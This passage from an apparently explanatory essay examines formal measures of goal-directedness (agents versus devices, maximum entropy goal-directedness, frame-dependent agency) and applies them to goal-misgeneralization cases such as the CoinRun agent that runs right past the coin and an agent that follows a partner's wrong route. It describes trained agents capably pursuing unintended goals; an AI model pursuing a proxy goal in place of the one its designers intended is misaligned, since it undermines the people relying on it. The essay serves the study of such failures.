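The last column gives the probability of being an agent, 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the device cost minus the agent cost. For the misgeneralizing path, Δ is 15.9, which leaves about one chance in eight million that it is a device, so the probability of being an agent is higher than the printed 0.9999. For the capability failure, Δ is −3, which gives 0.047 rather than the reported 0.0674. Rounding can account for the difference, because the reported figure requires the costs to differ by about 2.63, and costs that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anywhere from 2 to 4.

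The 69 also matches the loss from blind guessing, since 50 × log 4 is 69.3. As in Orseau's earlier test with random movement, no device predicted the path well. The probability of being an agent is low because every goal on the list failed to predict the path.

The priors help explain why the other three results were so lopsided. The possible goals were every accessible square and the marked goal, wherever it was, all with equal weight. The devices were also weighted equally, but a device could detect only whether the cell in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, not its own position in the grid. A rule with so little information can't steer toward a particular square from an arbitrary starting point, so any efficient path to a fixed place was likely to look like an agent's.

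The check therefore shows that the definition can tell purposeful paths from aimless ones. However, none of the four scripts produced skilled but reactive behavior like that of the wall-follower in the 2018 experiments, which is the kind most likely to cause problems in CoinRun. The results also give only the probability that each path came from an agent, not a posterior over the agent's possible goals.

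### Measuring how well a goal predicts

A yes-or-no verdict between agent and device can hide how well the better description predicted. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It also starts from Dennett's idea that goals are justified by their usefulness in prediction, but it compares a goal's predictions with random guessing rather than with a set of devices.

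The calculation begins with a utility function U that the system might be pursuing. Observers can't assume that it pursues U perfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues construct a model policy for every level of success that is possible. Each model is as random as it can be while still achieving that level. They then choose whichever model best predicts the real policy π:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\rm maxent}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi^{\rm maxent}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

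D ranges over the system's decisions, Pa_D is the information the system has when it makes each one, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm scores the model's prediction of the decision, and the second scores a blind guess. MEG is the average amount by which the first score exceeds the second, summed over all decisions.

For a single decision, the model assigns each option a probability proportional to e^(β × the option's expected utility), where β measures how rational the system is. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. If β is negative, it tends to choose the worst option according to U.

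MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse, which can see it, moves toward it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model that matches the mouse's behavior has β = log 2, since 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average log score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A prediction that gives each direction equal probability scores log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable and would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

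Multiplying the utility by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves MEG the same, because neither changes what the mouse should do. A system's MEG is zero for any outcome it cannot affect.

Under this measure, success is stronger evidence that an agent was aiming for a target when the target is harder to reach. In one experiment, an agent crossed a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares beside a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to three, which let more policies do well, and the MEG of the best policy for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8. With four squares, it rose slightly to 18.9.

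They then searched for the utility function with the highest MEG. That score stayed between about 32 and 35 however large the target was. The best policy heads for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its behavior better than the goal it was built to serve. This makes MEG slightly awkward to use for detecting goal misgeneralization. With four target squares, the agent did exactly what its designers intended, yet their goal scored only 18.9 while another goal scored 35.4.

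Another weakness of MEG is that it compares the goal only with random guessing. A triangle that follows the walls is far from random, so it might get a high MEG for some goal involving walls even though a simple rule predicts its movement at least as well. Testing whether the goal predicts better than a good goal-free description requires the further comparison that Orseau and colleagues make.

### CoinRun with a single choice

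MEG is simple enough to apply by hand to a miniature version of CoinRun. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a level and can see where the coin is. It makes one choice, left or right, and after training it always goes right. The goal "go right" has utility +1 for going right and −1 for going left. The goal "get the coin" has utility +1 for reaching the coin and −1 for missing it.

In training, the coin is always on the right, so the two goals give every choice the same utility. Each goal predicts the agent perfectly, with a log score of 0, so both have a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The two goals are observationally equivalent in training, and a more refined measure of the same behavior can't distinguish them.

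If the coin is instead placed on the left or the right at random, "go right" still predicts every choice, and its MEG stays at 0.69. But the agent now goes toward the coin only half the time. A model that assigns probability p to the agent going toward the coin has an average score of ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The model therefore can't do better than a uniform guess, so the MEG of "get the coin" is 0.

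An apparently stricter test, in which the coin is always on the left, raises the MEG of "get the coin" back to 0.69. The agent still goes right, so it avoids the coin every time, and a model with a hugely negative β predicts this perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their formula counts systematic failure as just as goal-directed as systematic success, since neither is likely to be an accident. For anyone who dislikes this, they suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than random at achieving the goal.

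| Coin on the right | MEG of "go right" | MEG of "get the coin" | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% of the time | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50% of the time | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Never | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

With the corrected measure, a coin that is always on the left rules out "get the coin". It still can't distinguish "go right" from "avoid the coin", which would also score 0.69, because the coin's position is still perfectly correlated with direction. To tell all three goals apart, the experimenter has to vary the coin's position independently of the direction the agent prefers.

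In the real game, the character starts at the far left, so even a randomly placed coin is usually to the right, and an agent that ignores coins will spend much of the level approaching one. "Get the coin" would then predict many of its moves better than chance, so a positive score for that goal would be very little evidence that the agent cares about coins. It is more useful to compare that score with the score for "go right". The most informative moments are when the two goals call for different moves, such as after the agent has passed a coin and would have to turn back to get it.

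### Whether the CoinRun agent would pass

Langosco and colleagues calculated the mixtures only in the gridworld. For CoinRun, they supported their description of the agent with observations of its behavior and further experiments. It is therefore unclear whether CoinRun, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, satisfies their definition.

A goal might not predict an agent's behavior better than a goal-free description, or device. "Run right, and jump when something is in the way" looks a lot like the wall-follower's rule, which easily beat all four goals at predicting behavior in the 2018 experiments. Armstrong and colleagues' random rightward program nearly matched their trained agent's coin count, but it wasn't meant to predict that agent's moves one by one, as a device would have to.

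The case for attributing a goal to the CoinRun agent depends on how complex a goal-free rule for getting past the obstacles would have to be. The levels vary a great deal, and some of the obstacles move. If the rule has to specify when to jump for each gap width and monster position, it will start to resemble the long list of numbers inside AlphaGo, and "It is trying to get to the right-hand end" would be a shorter way to predict the same jumps. If a few lines are enough, the goal adds very little. Watching the agent run past the coin can't settle this, because both descriptions predict that it will.

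An experimenter could settle this by fitting a small model that sees only the few squares around the character, training a separate agent to reach the right-hand end, and comparing how well each predicts the original agent's recorded moves. She would have to decide how small the model should be, because a large enough network also counts as a device and could copy the agent's every move.

Langosco and colleagues divide low-scoring policies into goal misgeneralization and capability failure, and in their gridworld the capability failures are the ones classified as devices. By that division, an agent classified as a device would count as a capability failure even if it cleared every obstacle in an unfamiliar level. Such an agent has plainly kept its capabilities, whether or not it is pursuing anything, so the definition has no suitable category for skilled behavior that is only habit.

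Langosco and colleagues admit that their definition is of limited practical use because it is generally hard to choose a useful prior over goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system made up of several agents doesn't fit naturally into it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, still describes the field as lacking a definition of "goal" that would allow measurement.

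### Priors and the list of goals

The formulas from the 2018 gridworld show how much priors can matter for a path as simple as the CoinRun agent's. This dependence is easy to underestimate because Bayesian calculations usually become less sensitive to priors as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a walker heading right through empty squares makes 20 more moves to the right, and exactly one goal on the observer's list lies in that direction. Averaged over ε, the path has a probability of 1/21 under that goal. With four equally weighted goals, the path's probability for an agent is about 1/84, ignoring the tiny contributions of the other three. A device needs only one rule, because at every step the cell ahead is empty and the last move was to the right. Averaged over all the ways that rule might distribute its probability among four moves, the path's probability for a device is 6/(21 × 22 × 23),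 or 1/1,771. The path is therefore about 21 times as probable for an agent as for a device, and the probability that the walker is an agent is 95%.

If the observer considers 400 possible goals instead of four, as he might in a 20-by-20 grid, and only one still fits, the agents' total falls to 1/8,400. The probability that the walker is an agent then drops to 17%, even though its behavior hasn't changed. If it went on for 100 steps, the same calculation would raise the probability to about 81%, largely because the formula allows a device's occasional slips more freedom than an agent's and penalizes that freedom. None of these numbers is a good basis for concluding much about the walker's aims.

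An experiment by Orseau and colleagues shows the same sensitivity on a more complicated path, in which the triangle set off toward one balloon, then changed course and went to another. Under a prior that assumed a single fixed goal, the agents scored 92.1, worse than the devices' 64.5 (lower is better). Under a prior that allowed the goal to change along the way, the agents' score fell to 30.3, far better than the devices'. Allowing the goal to change is reasonable because people change their minds, but it means that whether the same path is attributed to an agent or a device depends on what the observer assumes about agents.

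Orseau and colleagues considered avoiding arbitrary lists by including every goal and every device that a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs, but they found problems on both sides. One fairly short program can take any goal and work out the best actions for it, and that program is itself a device. If only length counts, any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding a fixed length to its description. The agent description's advantage can never exceed the penalty for that added length, however long the observer watches.

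They propose to penalize devices for computing time as well, which counts heavily against a device that runs the planning program. But the scheme doesn't penalize agents for planning time, so it may now classify almost everything as an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length, so that a goal whose description is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ).

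Adam Shimi, a researcher who reviewed the proposal in 2021, called this correction ad hoc. The theory gives no basis for making the penalty exactly double. The correction was meant to exclude made-up goals that merely restate a system's behavior, but it also penalizes real goals that are complicated, so an agent may be classed as a device just because its goal is complicated. Shimi thought the experiments succeeded because the experimenters had picked the four goals by hand, so they did not have to search for a goal nobody had thought of. That seems right, and it also applies to CoinRun, where people proposed "go right" after watching the agent do it.

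Another, weaker objection of his was that a trivial goal, such as a reward that is the same everywhere, would always be the best predictor because every possible behavior is optimal for it. But in Orseau and colleagues' model, an agent that is indifferent between four moves chooses each with equal probability. A constant reward therefore predicts no better than random guessing, and any goal that implies the right move will soon predict better.

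A deeper problem is that an observer can make up a goal to fit a system's behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) let the observer choose both the system's goal and its beliefs about its environment. They find that every system then has at least one interpretation as a perfectly rational agent, though the interpretation may be trivial. They also find that a deterministic system, which always does the same thing in the same circumstances, has an interpretation that fits no other system.

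The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) constructs an imaginary environment for a given policy. Each step offers a three-in-four chance of success as long as the system has done exactly what the policy would do so far. After one departure from the policy, success becomes permanently impossible. Following the policy is therefore the only optimal behavior for a system that believes it is in this environment and has the goal of succeeding at least once. The construction works equally well for a triangle running in circles and for a Go program. McGregor and colleagues take their results to cast doubt on whether agents can, even in principle, be distinguished from non-agents by asking if their behavior is optimal for some task.

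A defender of the predictive view can reply that the imaginary environment contains a complete copy of the policy. Describing that environment takes at least as long as describing the device, so a prior that favors short descriptions gives it no advantage. This is a good reply, but it depends entirely on the prior. Some goal always fits perfectly, so only the observer's penalty for complexity distinguishes the Go program from the circling triangle.

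MacDermott and colleagues deal with the same problem by having the observer choose in advance which variables the goal may concern, leaving out the system's own actions. If actions were included, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, because it could be described as having the goal of acting exactly as it does. For this reason, they warn that an observer would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces. The choice of variables thus guards against trivial goals, as the prior does elsewhere. But if the observer leaves out the variables that the system's goal actually concerns, the system's MEG may be misleadingly low.

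MacDermott and colleagues also point out that MEG depends only on behavior in the situations a system actually visits. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. This is a serious limitation for studying goal misgeneralization, which concerns what happens when the situations change. They suggest that one might tell true goals from spurious ones by intervening on the environment and seeing which goals still predict behavior well, but they leave this to future work.

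### Mistakes that come from beliefs

Both approaches allow agents to be imperfect only in certain ways. In the agents-and-devices calculation, an agent usually takes the best action and otherwise takes any of the others with equal probability. Shimi objected that real mistakes are rarely like this. An average chess player makes bad moves against a grandmaster because he fails to see what his opponent is planning, and an observer who knows what he has overlooked could predict many of them.

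MEG does a little better here, because its models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But they still treat errors as random and cannot represent false beliefs. This matters for Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent, which may only have misjudged how fast trees grow back. A calculation that assumes the agent understands its world would have to attribute its behavior to a preference for felling trees quickly or to a very high error rate.

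*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by judging an agent's behavior against both the facts and the agent's internal beliefs about its surroundings. This requires looking inside the network, which Orseau's and MacDermott's groups had deliberately avoided. Without evidence from inside the network, the observer has to supply the agent's beliefs as well as the list of goals and the prior weights.

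Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency "relative" and the resulting probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that any such measure can be objective. Two observers can therefore watch the same recording, calculate correctly, and still disagree about whether it contains an agent.

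## The view that goals depend on the observer's description

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues that the problem is more basic than the choice of priors. Before calculating anything, an observer has to decide what counts as a goal, where the agent ends and its environment begins, and whether anything else in that environment has goals. The paper concludes that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively" and that a score for it shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

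If this view is correct, the claim that "the CoinRun agent wants to go right" is partly about the people who studied the agent. How much it is about them depends on which arguments for the view hold up. The main target of those arguments is MEG, which scores a goal by how much better it predicts behavior than random guessing does.

### Mice, stones and a black hole

The test cases all start from the mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. If there is no cheese, no way of moving will get the mouse any, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any mouse could. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that, under the definition, this mouse would have to count as pursuing cheese, along with everything else it cannot influence.

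MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system's MEG is zero for anything it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score available, so all behaviors are equally directed at the missing cheese. This is true, but it does not undermine the measure, because the behaviors are all at the bottom of the scale, where the goal has no predictive value.

The case does reveal a different weakness in maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), because a hungry mouse that sniffs in every corner of an empty maze has zero MEG for cheese even though it is plainly looking for something. To find out whether it wants cheese, the experimenter has to put some in the maze and watch what the mouse does.

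If the mouse is replaced with a stone, which can't move, the stone's behavior is trivially the best it can manage. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero result may already cover this case. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives another way to exclude stones. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper also describes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is excellent at reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

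An observer could still get a high score for the stone by describing it badly. Suppose she lists three options, "stay", "left" and "right", and notes that the stone stays every time. The goal of staying put then predicts its behavior perfectly, which gives a MEG of log 3, or 1.10. She can now attribute that goal to the stone, as one could to Dennett's lectern. But the score is high only because she mistakenly listed two moves that the stone can't make.

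In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the zero result may or may not apply here, depending on what it means to "affect" the utility. But the score can be calculated directly from the definition of MEG, without that result. Every policy achieves the same utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is a coin flip. The model's prediction is therefore no better than a blind guess, and the score is log ½ − log ½ = 0. If the observer also records which way the mouse went, a mouse that always goes left will score 0.69 for "go in from the left", a different goal that its behavior does support.

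The case of the two mice is harder. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move simultaneously. If they are racing, each mouse's best strategy depends on the other's. When mouse A walks away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG applies only to causal diagrams without loops, and this diagram has one. Game theorists have methods for such loops, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The observer must also assume from the start that the mice are competing or cooperating, which may be what she wanted to find out. Kenton and colleagues ran into a related problem when they applied their procedure for finding agents to a human and a robot with a shared goal, and it assigned all the decisions to a single agent.

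An observer who cares only about A can calculate A's MEG by recording how B behaves and treating B as part of A's surroundings. The result holds only while B keeps behaving that way, and it assumes that A knows how B behaves. This is a serious limitation for AI systems that work among people and other AI systems, but it hardly affects the CoinRun experiments, where only the agent learns. The difficulty of calculating MEG also doesn't show that there is nothing to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

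### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger

Their stronger argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese and eats it may have wanted that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. We can't tell from this one run whether it would chase a new piece put in place of the old one, or still go if it could only eat the cheese later. Rajcic and Søgaard state the problem generally. If a goal is a state of the world that meets conditions p₁ to pₙ, adding a condition gives a narrower goal, and without an exact definition of each goal it is very hard to tell which one the agent has. For example, a tennis player who wins in under an hour may have wanted only to win, or to win in under an hour.

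Experiments can answer many of these questions. For example, an experimenter can test whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese, and the result will favor one description over another. If two descriptions agree about what the mouse would do in every possible situation, an observer will make the same predictions with either one. But there is always another condition to test, so experiments can narrow the range of possible goals considerably without ever reducing it to one.

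MEG also tends to treat means as ends. Suppose the mouse's movements affect its hunger only through the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for some goal concerning cheese as for any goal concerning hunger. Similarly, an agent directed at an outcome next week must also appear directed at something tomorrow. This lets researchers test for goal-directedness without waiting a week, but a high score for cheese is no evidence that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake.

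Making a means unnecessary can help show whether an agent values it for itself. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues asked a language model to reach a goal square in a grid where it first needed a key to open a door. It picked up the key every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were toward the key. An agent that valued keys for themselves would presumably have picked up the key more often, so the key seems to have been mostly a means, though it was somewhat distracting.

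Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would settle what its goal is. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They explain this by arguing that very different weights can serve the same goal, so a goal has no fixed signature inside a network. The experiment is weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be right. A better classifier might succeed, and testing a network on a few examples from each task would probably show which one it had learned.

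### What "go right" leaves open

The same problem arises with CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent in one place as navigating to the right-hand end of the level and in another as having learned to "move right". Its goal could also be to finish the episode, since training episodes ended when it touched the coin at the end of the level. All three descriptions fit a successful training run, but they attribute different goals to the agent.

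The goal "finish the episode" explains the CoinRun agent's behavior poorly on its own. When the experimenters move the coin, touching it still ends the episode and reaching the wall doesn't, so an agent that wanted to finish would go for the coin or run into the nearest monster, which ends the episode sooner and would have done so throughout training. The agent generally does neither. Someone could still defend the description by adding that the agent wants to finish alive and falsely believes that episodes end at the wall. An agent with that goal and belief would behave just like one that wanted to reach the wall.

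Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish the goal "go right" from "reach the wall". The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. This counts against the wall as the goal, but the goal could still be "the end of the level" if that means the farthest point the agent can reach, a distinction nobody had needed to make while the wall was solid.

Langosco and colleagues allow that other objectives might explain the behavior, and they think it is enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. This is reasonable for their purpose, since neither "go right" nor "reach the farthest point" is the intended goal. But a prediction about a new kind of level may depend on which description is right.

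The goal attributed to an agent depends heavily on the experimenter's choices. In the gridworld where Langosco and colleagues tested their definition, every candidate goal was a square to reach. "Go right" was not a candidate, so the test would have classified an agent that simply went right as seeking some square on the right.

The choice of variables matters as much. Kenton and colleagues show that if a model leaves out the variable a system actually pursues but includes that variable's causes, their procedure will label those causes as the goal. If a model of the mouse omits hunger, for example, the procedure will label cheese as the goal. In CoinRun, an experimenter who records only the character's position cannot discover a goal that concerns coins.

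The test levels also limit which goals an experiment can tell apart. If every level has a solid wall, no amount of data would distinguish going right from going to the wall, just as levels with the coin always on the left cannot distinguish "go right" from "avoid the coin".

Even the number of agents in a system can depend on how detailed the model of it is. Many reinforcement learning systems, including the one trained on CoinRun, have an *actor* that picks actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. In Kenton and colleagues' detailed model, these are two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict the reward accurately. In a coarser model, they are a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate, but they reject a third that treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies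 that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from goals to agency in general, which it defines as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. It starts from an existing account with four conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that each condition depends on a choice the observer must make, and it calls the four choices together a *reference frame*.

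They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing, the stick could be part of her or part of the world she is exploring. Similarly, one can draw the boundary around a whole neural network, or around its last few layers and treat the rest as environment. This choice may change quantities such as the optimal policy.

The source of an action is just as hard to identify. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. In less obvious cases, an observer needs a causal model to decide. Abel and colleagues, citing Kenton's group, say the answer depends on which variables the model contains.

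For goals, they consider a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One can say that its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, and that a rock's goal is to convince everyone it is a rock. Anyone who wants to dismiss these descriptions as meaningless needs an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness.

Finally, a fixed policy can be adaptive in the sense that it responds differently to different situations, but it is not adaptive in the sense of changing how it responds to the same situation.

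Oddly, this last choice means that a trained network, such as the one in CoinRun, is generally not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it won't change its policy after training if its actions start to have different effects. The training process counts as an agent, because retraining would produce a different policy. Similarly, a thermostat counts as an agent only when taken together with the people who design it.

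The attributed goal may also change with where the observer draws the boundary of the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that networks became much better at going after the coin when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. So the training process seems aimed at the coin, while the finished network, trained without moving the coin, seems aimed at the right. These descriptions don't conflict, because the first predicts what retraining would produce and the second predicts what this network will do in the next level. Someone about to run the finished network needs the second description and would make bad predictions with the first.

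Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which therefore seems too strong. Their argument shows that an observer has to choose a frame, but not that every frame is equally good for a given purpose, and they themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice. In physics, a train's speed also depends on the frame, but that doesn't make the speed arbitrary. The comparison makes theories of agency look a little more developed than they are, because physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame, let alone a conversion rule.

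### Getting rich on a pattern

Long before these papers, the philosopher Richard Rorty held a similar view about human minds. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) describes his view as saying that the pattern we see when we interpret people as having beliefs and desires is only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett begins his answer with pictures made of dots.

Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example uses pictures of 900 black or white dots, all printed by a program that made five black bars on a white background and then changed some of the dots at random. Sending someone a picture by saying "five black bars" and listing the exceptions takes fewer than the 900 bits needed to list every dot.

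He gives no formula, but information theory supplies one. If a fraction e of the dots are wrong, the exceptions cost about

$$900\,\bigl[-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\bigr]$$

bits. With 1% of the dots wrong, that is about 73 bits, and with 25% wrong it is about 730, which still beats 900. With half of them wrong, it is the full 900, and there is no longer any pattern to find. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices used the same kind of score.

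Two people can see different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using the simple bars and accepts a high error rate, and Brown, who finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time. If both patterns are real, both men will get rich. If Jones is wrong 25% of the time, listing the exceptions over 900 dots takes about 730 bits for Jones and 258 for Brown, so Brown has the shorter description overall if his extra rule takes less than 472 bits to state. Jones may still prefer his own pattern because it is quicker to use. Dennett remarks that astrologers also see patterns everywhere, but that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them.

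Rajcic and Søgaard agree with Dennett that several interpretations can be valid if each predicts successfully. They conclude that objective measurement is impossible, while Dennett concludes that there can be several real patterns. Much of this disagreement is about the word "objective". Once the experimenters have fixed the candidate goals, the variables and the test levels, it is a matter of fact whether "go right" predicts the agent's moves better than "get the coin". Rajcic and Søgaard come close to granting this. They don't think the measures are misguided, and they ask researchers to state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only where they fit.

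Dennett's criterion is easy to meet, however. The rule "press right, and jump when something is in front of you" is also shorter than a list of the CoinRun agent's every move, so a real pattern in the agent's behavior isn't necessarily a goal. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account commits him to and proposes a stricter test, which requires that a short program be able to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. Even McGregor and colleagues, who proved that every system has some interpretation as a rational agent, don't regard all interpretations as equally good. They suspect that it rarely if ever helps to explain a real agent as believing that it must act exactly as it does or fail. They also admit that their framework can't yet rank one interpretation above another.

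Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may be equally good even when they disagree about what she will do. He imagines Brown and Jones with rival accounts of Ella's beliefs and desires. The accounts mostly agree, but they sometimes lead to different predictions, even about a matter of life and death. When the two men bet on these predictions, each wins some of the time, with no pattern that would help either improve his account. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, since the choice of temperature scale never changes the prediction of whether a pond will freeze.

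He does think that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, and that one sign of this is a defense that needs more and more far-fetched beliefs. Someone could defend "get the coin" this way by saying that the agent wants the coin but believes coins are always at the far right, and doesn't recognize the one it has just run past. When the agent reaches the end, finds no coin there and keeps jumping at the wall, the defender must add that it believes the coin is there anyway. The defender can always add another belief, but each one only makes "get the coin" predict what "go right" already predicted without it.

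## Whether competence in a new setting shows that the agent has a goal

Someone who thinks the agent's goal is to get the coin can say that it wanted the coin but failed to get it, without inventing more beliefs for the agent. Experimenters require competence in the test mainly to rule out this explanation. If the agent still clears the gaps and avoids the monsters, a general loss of ability can't explain why it leaves behind a coin that is one easy jump away.

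The distinction predates the experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called such failures *benign* if the agent stops behaving capably in the new situation, and *malign* if it capably pursues something unintended.

Competence is weaker evidence that the agent has a goal at all, as the wall-following triangle in Orseau and colleagues' grid showed.

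### An agent that follows its partner

One of the best contrasts between breakdown and misdirected skill comes from an agent that DeepMind built for another purpose. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent meant to learn by watching others. It moves through a hilly three-dimensional world and must visit several colored spheres in a cyclic order that it isn't told. The first sphere it enters always earns 1 point. After that, it gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one. Both directions around the cycle are correct, so with five spheres a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

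During training, a scripted expert that knew the order often accompanied the agent and then disappeared. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the route and continue alone. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed correctly ran in the direction the expert had shown, although the opposite direction would have earned the same reward.

Shah and colleagues then put this agent in two unfamiliar situations. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, the capability failure already described. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in an incorrect order, it followed the partner skillfully past the obstacles but scored worse than a random policy.

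Under the scoring rules, a more skilled agent can score lower. If an agent enters k spheres and all but the first are wrong, its score is 2 − k. After 20 spheres it has −18 points, and a faster agent would have lost even more in the same time. The stuck agent loses almost nothing. An aimless agent would rarely do as badly as the follower, so a score far below random suggests that the agent's behavior is systematic.

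"Reproduce the route that the partner showed" is a more accurate description than "follow the partner" because it also covers the agent's behavior after the partner disappears. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already tried an expert that demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, and the agent kept repeating that route by itself.

It is less clear that the agent could have done what its designers wanted. Ideally, it would have noticed that it was losing points, stopped following its partner and found the right order by trial and error. The agent observes its past rewards, and Shah and colleagues say that realizing its mistake should be straightforward "in principle". But Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the agent cannot solve the task without a partner.

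In their training runs, an agent in a small, flat world with four spheres first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order for itself. When the experimenters instead made the world larger as the agent improved, it never learned to work out the order. Shah and colleagues tested an agent trained with a more elaborate version of this increasing difficulty, so it may have kept following a bad partner because it had no other way to play.

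### Competent at what?

Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ on whether the agent must be able to carry out the intended goal in the test. The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues requires only that the policy act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to carry out the intended goal, and if it can't, they call the result a capability failure.

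A hypothetical case shows how much the two definitions differ. The experimenters move the coin to a platform above a row of monsters. The agent turns toward the coin in 95 of 100 levels, tries to reach it, and dies in 80 of them.

| Standard | Verdict on the agent that dies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco's formal definition | Goal misgeneralization | Its reward is low, and a goal predicts its moves well |
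| Langosco's informal description | Not goal misgeneralization | It pursues the intended goal |
| Langosco's count of CoinRun failures | Not goal misgeneralization | It doesn't reach the end of the level |
| Shah's definition, if brief tuning would not help | Capability failure | It can't do the intended task |
| Shah's definition, if brief tuning would help | Unclear | It is able to get the coin, and it is already good at approaching it |

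The formal definition gives the wrong answer here because the agent has the goal its designers intended but is bad at jumping. Langosco and colleagues' informal description avoids this mistake because, in it, the agent appears to optimize a reward different from the intended one. Adding that condition would fix the formal definition, since the calculation already gives the most probable goal.

They count failures more carefully than the formula requires. On test levels, they count goal misgeneralization only when the agent reaches the end without getting the coin. They separately measure how often the agent dies or gets stuck on levels like those in training. Brown and Young similarly record how often an agent in their mazes reaches neither object within 200 steps.

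Shah and colleagues' extra requirement has an odd result when tuning would help the agent get the coin. The agent then has the ability to get the coin but fails to, and it performs another task well, which is approaching the coin. If "approach the coin" counts as a goal, the agent has misgeneralized, though most people would say that it was trying to get the coin and needed practice.

The follower meets the formal definition more easily than it meets Shah and colleagues' definition. It has a recognizable aim and scores very poorly, but nobody has shown that it could find the right order in the test. The table lists only two capabilities for this example, crossing the terrain and imitating another agent, and neither is enough to find the order without help.

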